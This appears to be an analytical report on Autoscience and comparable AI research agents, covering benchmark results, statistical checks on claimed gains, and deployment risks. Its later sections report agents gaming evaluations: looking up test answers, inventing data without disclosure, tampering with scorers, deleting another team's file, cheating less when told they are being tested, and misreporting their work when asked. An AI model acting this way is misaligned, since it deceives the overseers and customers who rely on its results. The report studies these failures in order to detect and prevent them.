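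Lukyanenko's agents made similar mistakes. Claude repeatedly tried to write code specifically for the three test wells it could see, although Kaggle would replace them with hidden ones. Agents also let information from the answers leak into the training data, changed datasets without telling him and confidently invented reasons for changes in the score. He was there to catch these mistakes, but an agent could hardly have made most of them in Santa 2025, because the tree-packing contest had no training data and no hidden test. The medal therefore doesn't show how often Autoscience's system makes such mistakes when nobody is checking, which a bank would need to know.

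## How good are comparable agents, and what can a startup add?

Autoscience has announced a silver medal but not its rank, and it has published no measured results from customers. The performance of similar agents is therefore the best guide to what its system can do. Their developers have published far more results, including several tests from the second half of 2026.

### Medals in past Kaggle contests

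The best-known test is *MLE-bench*, which OpenAI built from 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent gets each contest's description and data, usually has 24 hours, and submits a file of predictions. OpenAI didn't have Kaggle's hidden test answers, so it split the public training data into new training and test sets. It compares the agent's score on the new test set with the original human leaderboard and counts how often the agent would have earned at least a bronze medal.

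In contests with fewer than 250 teams, a top-40% finish earns bronze. MLE-bench also counts medals in contests where Kaggle awarded none. For that reason, *When Agents Train Algorithms* argues against comparing an agent's medal rate with a person's.

In October 2024 the best agent, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model, earned medals in 17% of its attempts. By February 2026 several systems had passed 60%.

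| System | Language model | Hours per contest | Medal rate | Used leaked answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | Four models from three companies | 24 | 77.8% | Yes |
| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 62.7% | Yes |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% | No |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% | No |
| PiEvolve, shorter run | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 52.0% | No |
| Leeroo | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 50.7% | No |

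The last column shows whether developers report that their agent used leaked answers, because some of the contests give answers away. In one, agents predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, and a field in the data reveals the answer. The benchmark's maintainers list four contests with serious leaks, but they have postponed the repairs until a second version so that existing scores stay comparable. Four contests out of 75 can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score, and Disarray is 16 points ahead of the best systems that used no leaks. It is therefore probably still the strongest system in the table, unless it found unlisted leaks.

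The results in the table are also somewhat encouraging for startups, because the software around a model clearly matters. Three systems built mainly on the same language model won medals in 51% to 61% of attempts, and the lowest-scoring one had twice as much time as MLEvolve. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the range was 39% to 60%. However, developers can tune this software to these particular contests, so some of the advantage may disappear on a customer's data. MLEvolve's code is also free to download. Autoscience has no entry on the leaderboard.

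### How well agents choose experiments

An agent can fail at MLE-bench because it has poor ideas or because it writes poor code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the ideas separately. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. Other agents monitor the exchange to make sure neither side does the other's job.

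Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight open-ended tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers in training. They did publish a similar, unused task, in which the researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is a small language model's average error across all nine. The pool has 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal share for each language would be about 55 million tokens, so the researcher must either repeat the Zulu text four or five times or give Zulu less than its share. The best mix isn't obvious, so the researcher has to run experiments to find it.

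For comparison, the team recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. The experts had the same coding agent as the models and the same limits of 40 hours of GPU time within 120 hours, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model's score was the average of its six attempts per task, a slightly harsher standard than the experts faced.

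Jaffe and Sherburn define efficiency as a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours ÷ model's GPU hours, to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so the team compares how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. The attempt that finished lower counts as taking all 40 hours. If the expert finished lower and the model passed the expert's final score after 16 hours, the multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5. If the model finished lower and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The team combines the results with a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as fast as the expert on one task and half as fast on another gets √(2 × 0.5) = 1.

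A model gets no credit under this ratio for exceeding the expert's final score. To distinguish the newest models, the team compared them with Claude Opus 5.0 and then converted the results using Opus 5.0's comparison with the experts.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 0.07. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the GPU, while an expert's cost $9,123, most of it presumably pay. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were few tasks and results varied enormously between them. Its score covers only seven of the eight tasks because it refused to do the other one.

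This efficiency is worth little to the bank, whose detector costs about $2 to train, and far more to the company with the $768 training runs. A multiplier of 2.3 also doesn't mean the finished model is 2.3 times as good. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results only about every 15 months.

### What the agents still did badly

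The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment and so seldom gave up on an idea halfway through.

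The models also had the advantage of a clear target. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn took away the validation set and didn't tell the model how they would score its work. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, these drops could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version. Still, the result fits the problem of the honest customers whose cards stop working, since a business often has to work out what it wants to measure before an agent can improve it.

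To see how original the work was, the team had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final entries into four groups:

- **Tuned:** the entry follows a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** it combines known methods in a new way.
- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one known method.
- **Invented:** at least one part doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments invented a method, and neither did any of about 1,600 others from the most efficient runs. The experts didn't invent any either. Of their entries, 20% tuned existing methods, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified them. Among the models' experiments, combinations were the most common kind in runs at least half as efficient as the expert's. A good combination of known methods is enough for a company that wants a better fraud detector, and Autoscience promises to find such combinations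 in the literature.

### Aiden in Parameter Golf

Aiden, an agent from the startup Weco, has come closest to demonstrating that promise publicly. It entered Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI held in spring 2026. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, contestants had at most ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model with the lowest possible error on held-out text. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes. More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries. OpenAI reran every entry on the main leaderboard and confirmed that each had set a record at the time.

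Weco's chief executive, Jiang (2026), reports in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that seven of the 47 entries on that leaderboard were Aiden's. The most successful person had three. Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments on one machine in about 22 days, or roughly one every 24 minutes. If the machine had eight GPUs, like the one in the contest rules, the computing would have cost about $8,400 at $2 per GPU-hour. Aiden was selective about what it submitted, and 28% of its entries reached the leaderboard.

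OpenAI says the vast majority of entrants mentioned using agents, so Aiden beat people who had agents of their own. That makes its result more impressive, and more relevant to a company deciding whether to pay a specialist or give its own engineers a coding agent.

Almost all of Aiden's ideas came from people. Jiang traces one record to a paper on "gated attention", a way for a language model to control how much information passes through one of its components. Adding it cut the error from 1.0719 to 1.0680 bits per byte, but the extra parameters pushed the file over the size limit. Aiden then stored the parameters less precisely, which made the file small enough but raised the error to 1.0718, so the idea looked worthless at that point.

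Then another contestant published a new way of splitting text into tokens that handles capital letters separately. Aiden combined it with the other two changes and, after about five more days of experiments, reduced the error to 1.0655, which was only 0.6% below where it started but enough for a record. This ability to fix a method that breaks a limit would be useful to businesses, because a customer's model also has limits on size and speed that a paper's authors never had to consider. However, Aiden had about 1,000 people supplying new ideas for its exact problem, and a bank's fraud team doesn't.

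### ScientistTwo and its AI reviewers

Google's ScientistTwo works without human help and beat the best human result on 86 of 107 published problems. According to Nam and colleagues, it first lists the weaknesses of the existing method, proposes ideas to fix them, and tries the most original ones on a small part of the benchmark. Ideas that pass this test go on to the full benchmark. It then removes parts of the best method one at a time to find out which help. Finally, it writes a paper, has an AI reviewer criticise it, and runs more experiments to answer the criticisms.

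Across the 86 successes, the average gain was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%. A few very large gains pull the average up, so the median is a better guide to a typical success. ScientistTwo has to beat the figure the original researchers reported, and a weak baseline in the original paper would make this easier. Each problem took two to three days and cost $3,765 on average.

AI systems did most of the judging. One reviewer, ScholarPeer, accepted 91.9% of the 86 papers, and another, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, accepted 72.1%. The lower figure is more trustworthy because ScientistTwo had used ScholarPeer's comments to improve its drafts. On a group of 49 papers, a second round of these revisions raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 80% to 94%, while Stanford's fell from 73% to 69%. The second round seems to have made ScholarPeer more likely to accept the papers without making them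 better.

Nam and colleagues also had nine experienced people read 33 of the papers. These readers rated the papers on par overall with accepted papers written by humans, somewhat better on experiments and very slightly worse on method. The panel was small, but its ratings broadly agree with those of the AI reviewers.

This is a big change from only a few months earlier. In *FARS* (2026), published in June, an AI reviewer placed 1.8% of that system's 165 papers above the acceptance threshold, and no paper from six earlier systems reached it. The two tests may have used different reviewers, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

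### Adaption automates fine-tuning

Many companies take a model that somebody else has trained and continue training it on a smaller set of examples from their own work, which is called fine-tuning. A bank might fine-tune a language model to sort customers' letters about disputed payments. Its engineers would have to decide which letters to include, how large the training steps should be and when to stop, since a model that trains too long on a few thousand letters starts to memorise them and can lose some of its general ability.

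The startup Adaption sells AutoScientist, which automates this process and is unrelated to the system in the paper *AutoScientists*. Mozilla Ventures' *Adaption aims big with AutoScientist*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the product as an automated approach to conventional fine-tuning that helps models learn particular skills quickly. Adaption is especially interested in using it on the most advanced models.

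AutoScientist competes with Autoscience for customers who need a fine-tuned language model. It is less of a threat in fraud detection, where models usually learn from tables of payments and there may be no general model worth starting from.

### What general agents already do

The cheapest alternative to Autoscience is to give a general coding agent the data and tell it to keep working. DrivenData, which runs data-science contests, tried this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using models that were current around the start of 2026. Its staff gave each agent 24 hours and no expert advice. In a past contest that used tables of survey answers to predict who gets vaccinated, Claude Code finished ahead of 89% of entrants. It closed 93% of the gap between the score of the organisers' simple starter solution and the winning score.

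If the bank's detector caught 1,200 frauds and the best possible version caught 1,300, covering 93% of the distance would mean catching 1,293, which would leave a specialist only seven more to find. But in a contest to score recordings of young children's reading exercises, Codex covered only 46% of the distance, and Claude Code's final entry was worse than the starter solution. A specialist has much more to offer when the data are unusual, or when the customer has already gone well beyond a simple starting point.

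Working longer also helped. Codex's best entry rose from 12th to 7th of 37 when DrivenData got it to keep working on the recordings for nine days. On their own, the agents rarely started a training run longer than 15 minutes, which a company could fix with fairly simple software or a better prompt.

Newer general agents have also been among the leaders in a public contest. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) describes running Codex and Claude Code on a computing cluster to compete for the fastest optimiser. His team restarted the agents once before people overtook them, and again afterwards with the human records to build on.

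The number of free research tools is also growing. Karpathy's autoresearch is public, and so is the code for the Anthropic agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Those agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

### What Autoscience could add

Differences on MLE-bench suggest that Autoscience could still justify its fee by making better use of the same language models. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Ha (2026) removed parts of a research system and measured the effect. His results similarly suggest that reliable autonomous research depends on how the software coordinates the agents as well as on the underlying model.

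Running 100 attempts at once is a weaker selling point, because a Fortune 500 company can afford to do that without Autoscience. Even at TasteVal's $282 per attempt, 100 attempts would cost about as much as three by experts. The company would be paying Autoscience to make the attempts different from one another and to pick a winner that is really better.

Somebody also has to connect the agents to the customer's code, and how they do it can determine whether the results are valid. Jiang describes an experiment by Weco on a fraud-detection program whose original code handled training and evaluation data in the same function. Across 18 runs, the agent's best programs leaked information between the two datasets in 13 ways. Weco then rewrote the code so that the function that learned from the data received only the training set, and found no leaks in another 18 runs. A bank's own engineers could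 do the same, but only if they knew to look for the problem. A company that connects agents to many customers' systems should get good at this quickly.

Deployment may be the most promising part of Autoscience's offer, but it is also the part for which the company has shown the least evidence. MLE-bench, TasteVal and ScientistTwo all stop when a program gets a good score, and none of them tests whether the new model answers fast enough at the till or still works three months later. If Autoscience's "automated engineers" can handle deployment reliably, they would save customers work that the published research agents leave undone.

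### How long an advantage would last

The biggest threat to a startup's software is the next general-purpose model. Jaffe and Sherburn built an improved version of their agent that had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It made Opus 5.0 about 1.4 times as efficient but cost 53% more. The gain was small enough to be due to chance, and at the recent rate of progress, customers would get the same gain by waiting six weeks for better models.

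In another comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn let Claude Opus 4.8 work alone in Claude Code instead of sending its experiments to a separate coding agent. Its efficiency was 0.80, practically the same as the 0.84 it had with the separate agent, and it cost about half as much. This suggests that once an agent has decent software around it, more elaborate software may add little. The result is consistent with the large differences on MLE-bench, because both of the setups compared here were competent.

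Autoscience can partly protect itself by switching to each new model as it comes out. Its advantage lasts if its software makes every model 1.4 times as efficient, but disappears if new models can do the same work without the software. Training its own reasoning models would make the company less dependent on suppliers, but it would then have to keep up with laboratories that spend far more than $14 million.

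Some of those suppliers are also potential rivals. Google Cloud's research group built MARS and ScientistTwo. Google Cloud already sells computing to large companies, and it could offer a research agent to customers whose data it stores. The nearest competitor among the startups is Weco, which offers Aiden as an autonomous engineer that tests its own ideas and runs inside the customer's environment.

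| Supplier | What it offers | Public evidence | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscience | A managed service from research papers to live models | Workshop papers and a Kaggle silver medal | Deployment, if it works |
| Weco | Aiden, and a platform that works with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor | Seven Parameter Golf records | A detailed public record |
| Adaption | Automated fine-tuning | Product launch | A simple, well-defined job |
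| Google | MARS and ScientistTwo, as research systems | Past Kaggle contests and 107 published problems | Money, models and existing cloud customers |
| General coding agents | Claude Code or Codex, run by the customer's staff | DrivenData's contests and TasteVal | Price, and automatic gains from new models |

Jiang argues that as automated search improves, the lasting advantage will come from private evaluation data and from knowing what to measure. This is a problem for Autoscience because the private data belong to its customers. It could, however, own a record of which ideas worked on which kinds of model. Synthetic Sciences, a two-person startup that offers a free research tool, has a similar strategy. Its founders think that records of the research process are the way to build scientific models with good judgement, according to YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences* (2026). To build such a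 record, Autoscience would need banks and manufacturers to let it learn from their projects and use the lessons for other customers, possibly including their competitors.

### A test that would settle it

Autoscience could show what it adds by competing with a general agent to improve the same customer's model. The customer would give both the same data, computing budget and time. Its own engineers should compete too, using their usual AI tools. The customer could then compare all three on the measures that the March announcement lacked, including results on an unseen test set and after some months in production.

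In the fraud example, suppose the old detector catches 1,200 frauds, a general agent's version catches 1,240 and Autoscience's catches 1,255. Autoscience could truthfully advertise catching 55 more frauds per 100,000 payments, but the customer could have caught 40 of them almost for free with the general agent, so Autoscience adds the other 15.

Whether catching 15 more frauds per 100,000 payments is enough depends on the size of the bank. If each extra fraud caught saves $200, a bank with 100 million payments a year would save $3 million, which would easily justify a substantial fee. A bank with a million payments would save $30,000, which would barely cover the cost of arranging a deal. This may be why Autoscience is targeting Fortune 500 companies, since a small improvement over free tools is worth selling only to customers with very many transactions.

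One such comparison wouldn't be enough, because an agent can do very well on one problem and badly on the next. Results from ten or so customers, including the failures, would be far more convincing. Autoscience would also have to repeat the comparison when a stronger general model came out. If its lead shrank from 15 frauds to 3, customers would be better off waiting for new models. If it stayed near 15 for two or three new generations, the company would have something its larger rivals don't give away. Contract renewals would provide similar evidence without exposing anyone's data, since a bank that has tried both has little reason to keep paying for the more expensive one unless it works better.

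## When is an improvement found by an agent not real?

In the fraud example, the agent's best version caught 1,240 of the 2,000 frauds in the validation set, 40 more than the baseline. The detector may be better, but this gain of 2 percentage points could also come from luck, a bug in the scoring, an unnoticed change of dataset or cheating by the agent. A bank needs different checks to rule these out.

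### What luck alone can do

Suppose the new loss function made the detector no better or worse. The old and new detectors still wouldn't catch exactly the same frauds. Say that only one of them catches the fraud in 240 of the 2,000 cases. Each of those cases is like a coin toss that puts the new detector one fraud ahead or one behind. The other 1,760 don't affect the gap.

A toss worth +1 or −1 has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the variances of independent tosses add up. The variance of the gap is therefore 240:

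standard deviation = √240 ≈ 15.5 frauds, or 15.5/2,000 ≈ 0.77 percentage points

Catching 40 more frauds is a lead of about 2.6 standard deviations. A candidate with no real advantage would lead by that much about once in 170 tries, so the result would be good evidence if the bank had tested only one candidate.

Agents test many versions and keep the best. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If 100 candidates are all exactly as good as the baseline, the top scorer will beat it by about 2.51 × 15.5 = 39 frauds, or 1.9 points, by chance alone.

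| Equally good candidates tried | Average lead of the best one | In percentage points | Chance that at least one leads by 40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 frauds | 0 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 13 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 10 | 24 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 100 | 39 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | over 99% |

The agent in the example made only three full training runs, so its result could be luck, but that's unlikely. If 100 agents had each submitted one version, the bank should have expected the best one to do about this well even if none of them was a real improvement.

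Real searches don't quite fit these assumptions. All the candidates are compared with the same baseline, so if it happened to do badly on these 2,000 frauds, every candidate looks good. If any two candidates also disagree on about 240 frauds, this shared luck reduces the average lead of the best of 100 to about 27 frauds, or 1.4 points. The average lead is smaller still when the candidates are more alike.

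Frauds often come in batches, because a gang uses the same trick on many cards, and a detector may catch a whole batch or none of it. If the 240 disagreements were 60 batches of four, the standard deviation would double to 31 frauds. Some candidates will also be better than the baseline. The candidate with the highest validation score is then usually both better and lucky, so its score overstates a real gain.

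### What the test set can settle

Suppose the bank's unused test set also contains 2,000 frauds. Before looking at it, the bank decides to accept the winner only if it catches at least 26 more of them than the baseline. The winner's luck doesn't carry over to these new payments. A winner that is no better than the baseline passes about 5% of the time, while one with a true lead of 40 passes about 84% of the time. These rates are the same whether the agents tried three versions or 1,000, because the bank tests only one of them on this set.

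If the winner fails, the bank can't try the runner-up on the same test set without bringing back the selection effect. Smaller gains take more data to confirm. At the same rate of disagreement, the bank would need about 30,000 frauds for an 80% chance of confirming a gain of half a point.

A test set can't expose a fault that it shares with the training data. Suppose the bank's records include the date on which a customer got their money back. Staff fill in that field for most frauds and for hardly any honest payments, so a detector that uses it will do very well on all the stored data, including the test set. But the field is always empty when a payment is made. To prevent this, somebody has to list the facts the bank knows at that moment and remove the rest from the data before the agents start.

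### Why long searches went wrong

A lucky score does more harm in the middle of a search than at the end, because agents build their next attempts on the one with the best score so far. Earlier studies of Kaggle agents found that test results could peak and then get worse as a search went on. Researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning the agents had gradually fitted their models to the validation data.

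In *AIRA2* (2026), Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, University College London and Oxford tested another explanation. They suspected that the scores themselves were unreliable. In many systems, agents split the data themselves, then calculate and report their own scores. Two versions may then be scored on different validation data, and one can win because its cases were easier.

In the fraud example, changing the validation data between candidates doubles the noise in the comparison. When two equally good detectors are tested on the same 2,000 frauds, the standard deviation of the gap between them is 15.5 frauds. If each is tested on its own random sample of 2,000 frauds and catches 60% on average, the standard deviation is about 31.

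Bugs can cause worse errors. One agent was trying to predict which of two chatbots' answers people would prefer. Its program stored the outcomes as words but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned a loss of 0, which should mean that every prediction was right and completely certain. It would have returned 0 for any predictions. A search that relies on such a score will keep a useless model as its best version indefinitely. The bank could catch this bug in seconds by scoring some deliberately wrong predictions and checking whether the loss rises.

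AIRA2 splits the labelled data once, before the search starts, and uses the same split for every candidate. The agents train on 80% of the data. A separate program scores each candidate on another 10% and gives the agents the score but never the labels. The search doesn't use the last 10%, which serves only to choose the final entry. That entry is then scored on the benchmark's test set.

The team ran AIRA2 on 30 contests from MLE-bench and measured its percentile rank:

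percentile rank = (N − R)/(N − 1) × 100

Here N is the number of entries and R is the agent's place among them, so first place scores 100 and last place scores 0. Every row of the table except the last shows results with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 with eight GPUs | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| The same, but agents score themselves | 56.8% | 56.3% |
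| Eight GPUs, but agents share nothing | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| One GPU | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| AIRA2 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 83.1% |

AIRA2 kept improving for three days with hidden scoring, but without it, two extra days of computing on eight GPUs brought no improvement. The benefit of hidden scoring was 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72 according to the paper's table, but 13.0 and 18.4 according to its text.

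The researchers also checked whether the agents had overfitted to the 10% of data that guided the search. Choosing the final entry by its score on that data worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on data the search had never used. They concluded that noisy scores, rather than overfitting, had caused the earlier decline, but did not rule out overfitting in longer searches.

This is compatible with the selection effect, because a winner can be the right choice and still have an inflated score. The agents in these contests also start from scratch, so their attempts probably differ a lot in quality and luck rarely decides which one wins. Real improvements are harder to identify when the starting point is a bank's established fraud detector, because most candidates will catch only a few more or fewer frauds than it does.

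The version whose agents share nothing resembles Autoscience's parallel runs. Its eight agents started afresh after every attempt. They improved quickly but then levelled off, ending less than two points above a single-GPU run that could build on its earlier attempts. Autoscience's agents may do better if they keep notes on their own attempts.

### Perfect scores on spoiled data

Hidden scoring requires someone other than the agent to control the data and the metric. An AI scientist that designs its own experiments may control both. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (September 2025, revised that December), Nihar Shah and colleagues tested how two such systems use that control: The AI Scientist-v2, from Sakana, and Agent Laboratory, from the chipmaker AMD and Johns Hopkins University.

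The systems had to train a program to recognise whether sequences of coloured shapes followed a hidden rule. The researchers secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would match only about 80% or 70% of the labels. They planned to treat any score well above that as a sign that test answers had leaked into training.

The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs. It got these scores by using only part of the data or generating its own dataset, not by looking at the answers. The researchers had given it code for loading the full dataset, and some of its papers didn't mention the change. Shah and colleagues suspect that the system's internal feedback favours quick routes to a high score.

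Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and didn't disclose it in either paper. In one, it invented a dataset and reported a score of 66%. The highest possible score was 70%, so a reader checking for impossible scores would have missed it. The researchers found it by reading the code and logs.

They also tested whether the systems choose results by their test scores. They took five candidates from each of 20 projects and ranked them by training and validation performance. They then swapped the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices.

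| Candidate the system chose | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, swapped scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

Both systems used the test set as a second validation set, and The AI Scientist-v2 did so more heavily. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the software shows the systems the test scores before they choose. Withholding the scores until a system has made its choice would prevent this.

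The evidence for other kinds of selective reporting was mixed. When the researchers offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, neither system reliably picked the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed them, and The AI Scientist-v2 sometimes substituted measures of its own. But when The AI Scientist-v2 was given the best known scores for a list of datasets, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, up from 18% without those scores. A bank should therefore choose both the data and the measure in advance.

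### How much logs and code help

Shah and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit projects from both systems. For each of four kinds of failure, they assembled 100 projects with the failure and 100 without. They planted some of the failures where natural examples were scarce.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 51% | 74% |
| Correct verdicts on leaked test data | 46% | 80% |
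| Flawed projects that the auditor caught | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects that it wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped a lot, but it still flagged 30% of sound projects, which is a high rate. If 10 of 100 projects were flawed, such an auditor would flag about eight of them and 27 sound ones. People would have to examine about 35 projects and would still miss about two flawed ones.

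The experiments used language models from 2025. Newer models may be better auditors and better researchers, but even a capable agent can replace a dataset to save time, and more capable agents can take more kinds of shortcuts.

### When the agent goes after the score

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research. It beat the best published result on 11 of them, but after reading all the code, the researchers judged only six of those wins clean, with gains of 6% to 29%.

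In the worst case, on a benchmark of financial questions, the agent downloaded the original dataset from the internet, extracted the test answers and looked them up. It got a perfect score of 1.0, while the published best was 0.78. In a second case, the agent trained on data that included the test set. The other three wins relied on ready-made models that had probably already seen the test problems or learned nearly the same task. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the real-world setting a test is meant to imitate.

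A bank's agents can't find its fraud labels on the internet, but they can cheat in other ways. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more results from the tracker and explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

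The last column below is a calculation. It assumes 100 independent runs that each cheat at the measured rate.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance that at least one of 100 runs cheats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | over 99% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | over 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99% |
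| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99% |

Even the lowest rate is too high for a company that runs 100 agents and keeps the best result. If one agent fools the scorer, it will probably get the highest score, so the company will keep that result. The rates will differ on machine-learning work, and they are uncertain even for Gray Swan's scenarios, where the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

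Agents may also behave better in a test than on a real job. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which one added sentence told the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A model that recognises tests without being told could therefore cheat far less in them than on a customer's job.

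### Why asking the agent isn't enough

Telling agents not to cheat can reduce cheating without eliminating it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, with and without a warning, and audited 1,518 records of their work. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Stern instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Some also switched from looking up solutions online to probing the test's own software.

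Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated works no better. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. Peralice at first believed the descriptions and thought the automatic grader was wrong to call the solutions cheating. An agent can also be too optimistic. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which describes four attempts at agent-run research, one of them successful, lists declaring success despite obvious failures as a recurring problem.

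Auditors therefore have to compare what an agent reports with what it did, though they will still miss some cases. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated monitor that reads an agent's full reasoning and actions. The report treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

An auditor also has to keep a cheat away from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat carried over to a new task with an empty record, where 70% of the agents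 that had earlier seen one cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

This is an argument for keeping agents separate, as Autoscience does, even though AIRA2 got better results with sharing. To get the benefits of both, a company could let agents share their work only after an audit, and could delete rejected cheats from the shared record instead of marking them as rejected.

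### Which checks Autoscience describes

Autoscience has given a detailed account of its checks only for Carl's papers. AI News reported that those checks included code review, reruns and outside verification. Cowan told Undark that Carl's built-in standards include making results reproducible. The company doesn't appear to have explained how it tests the gains it delivers to customers.

| Why the gain isn't real | Check that catches it | What Autoscience has described |
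|---|---|---|
| The winner was lucky | One comparison on an unused test set | Nothing specific |
| The scorer is broken, or candidates face different data | A fixed scorer outside the agents' control, tried on wrong predictions | Nothing specific |
| The agent replaced or invented data | Comparing the report with the code and logs | Code review, for Carl's papers |
| The agent chose by test score | A log of every candidate and of when the agent saw its test score | Nothing specific |
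| The model uses facts that live use won't supply | A list of permitted data, and code review | Code review, for Carl's papers |
| The agent cheated | An audit of code and logs by someone other than the agent | Code review and outside verification, for Carl's papers |

Rerunning an experiment on the same data is a weak check for the selection effect. If a detector scored best because the validation set happened to suit it, a second run on the same payments will probably look just as good. Rerunning can still expose invented numbers and show how much a result depends on random choices during training.

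Line-by-line review is also hard to keep up at scale. MARS's best solutions averaged roughly 1,100 lines, so 100 finished solutions of that length would come to about 110,000 lines. Autoscience could avoid most of that work by ranking the candidates on validation data and auditing from the top down until one passes. It should then run only that candidate on the test set. If the company tested the candidates first and then found that the winner had cheated, it would need new data to judge the next one fairly.

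## What happens when agents work inside a company's systems?

A fraud detector that has passed a fair test on stored payments doesn't stop any fraud until it goes live. In its funding announcement, Autoscience promised agents that "continuously generate and ship improvements" to its customers' models. To ship improvements to a fraud detector, the agents need access to systems that hold cardholders' data and control whose cards work.

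### What the agents connect to

Machine-learning teams typically use five systems, and an agent needs different access to each.

| System | What it does | Access an agent needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Stores past payments and their labels | Read the training set, without names or card numbers | The agent exposes customers' data, changes records or reads the test set |
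| Code repository | Stores the programs and every past version | Read the code and change its own copy | The agent breaks a program that others use, or finds a password in old code |
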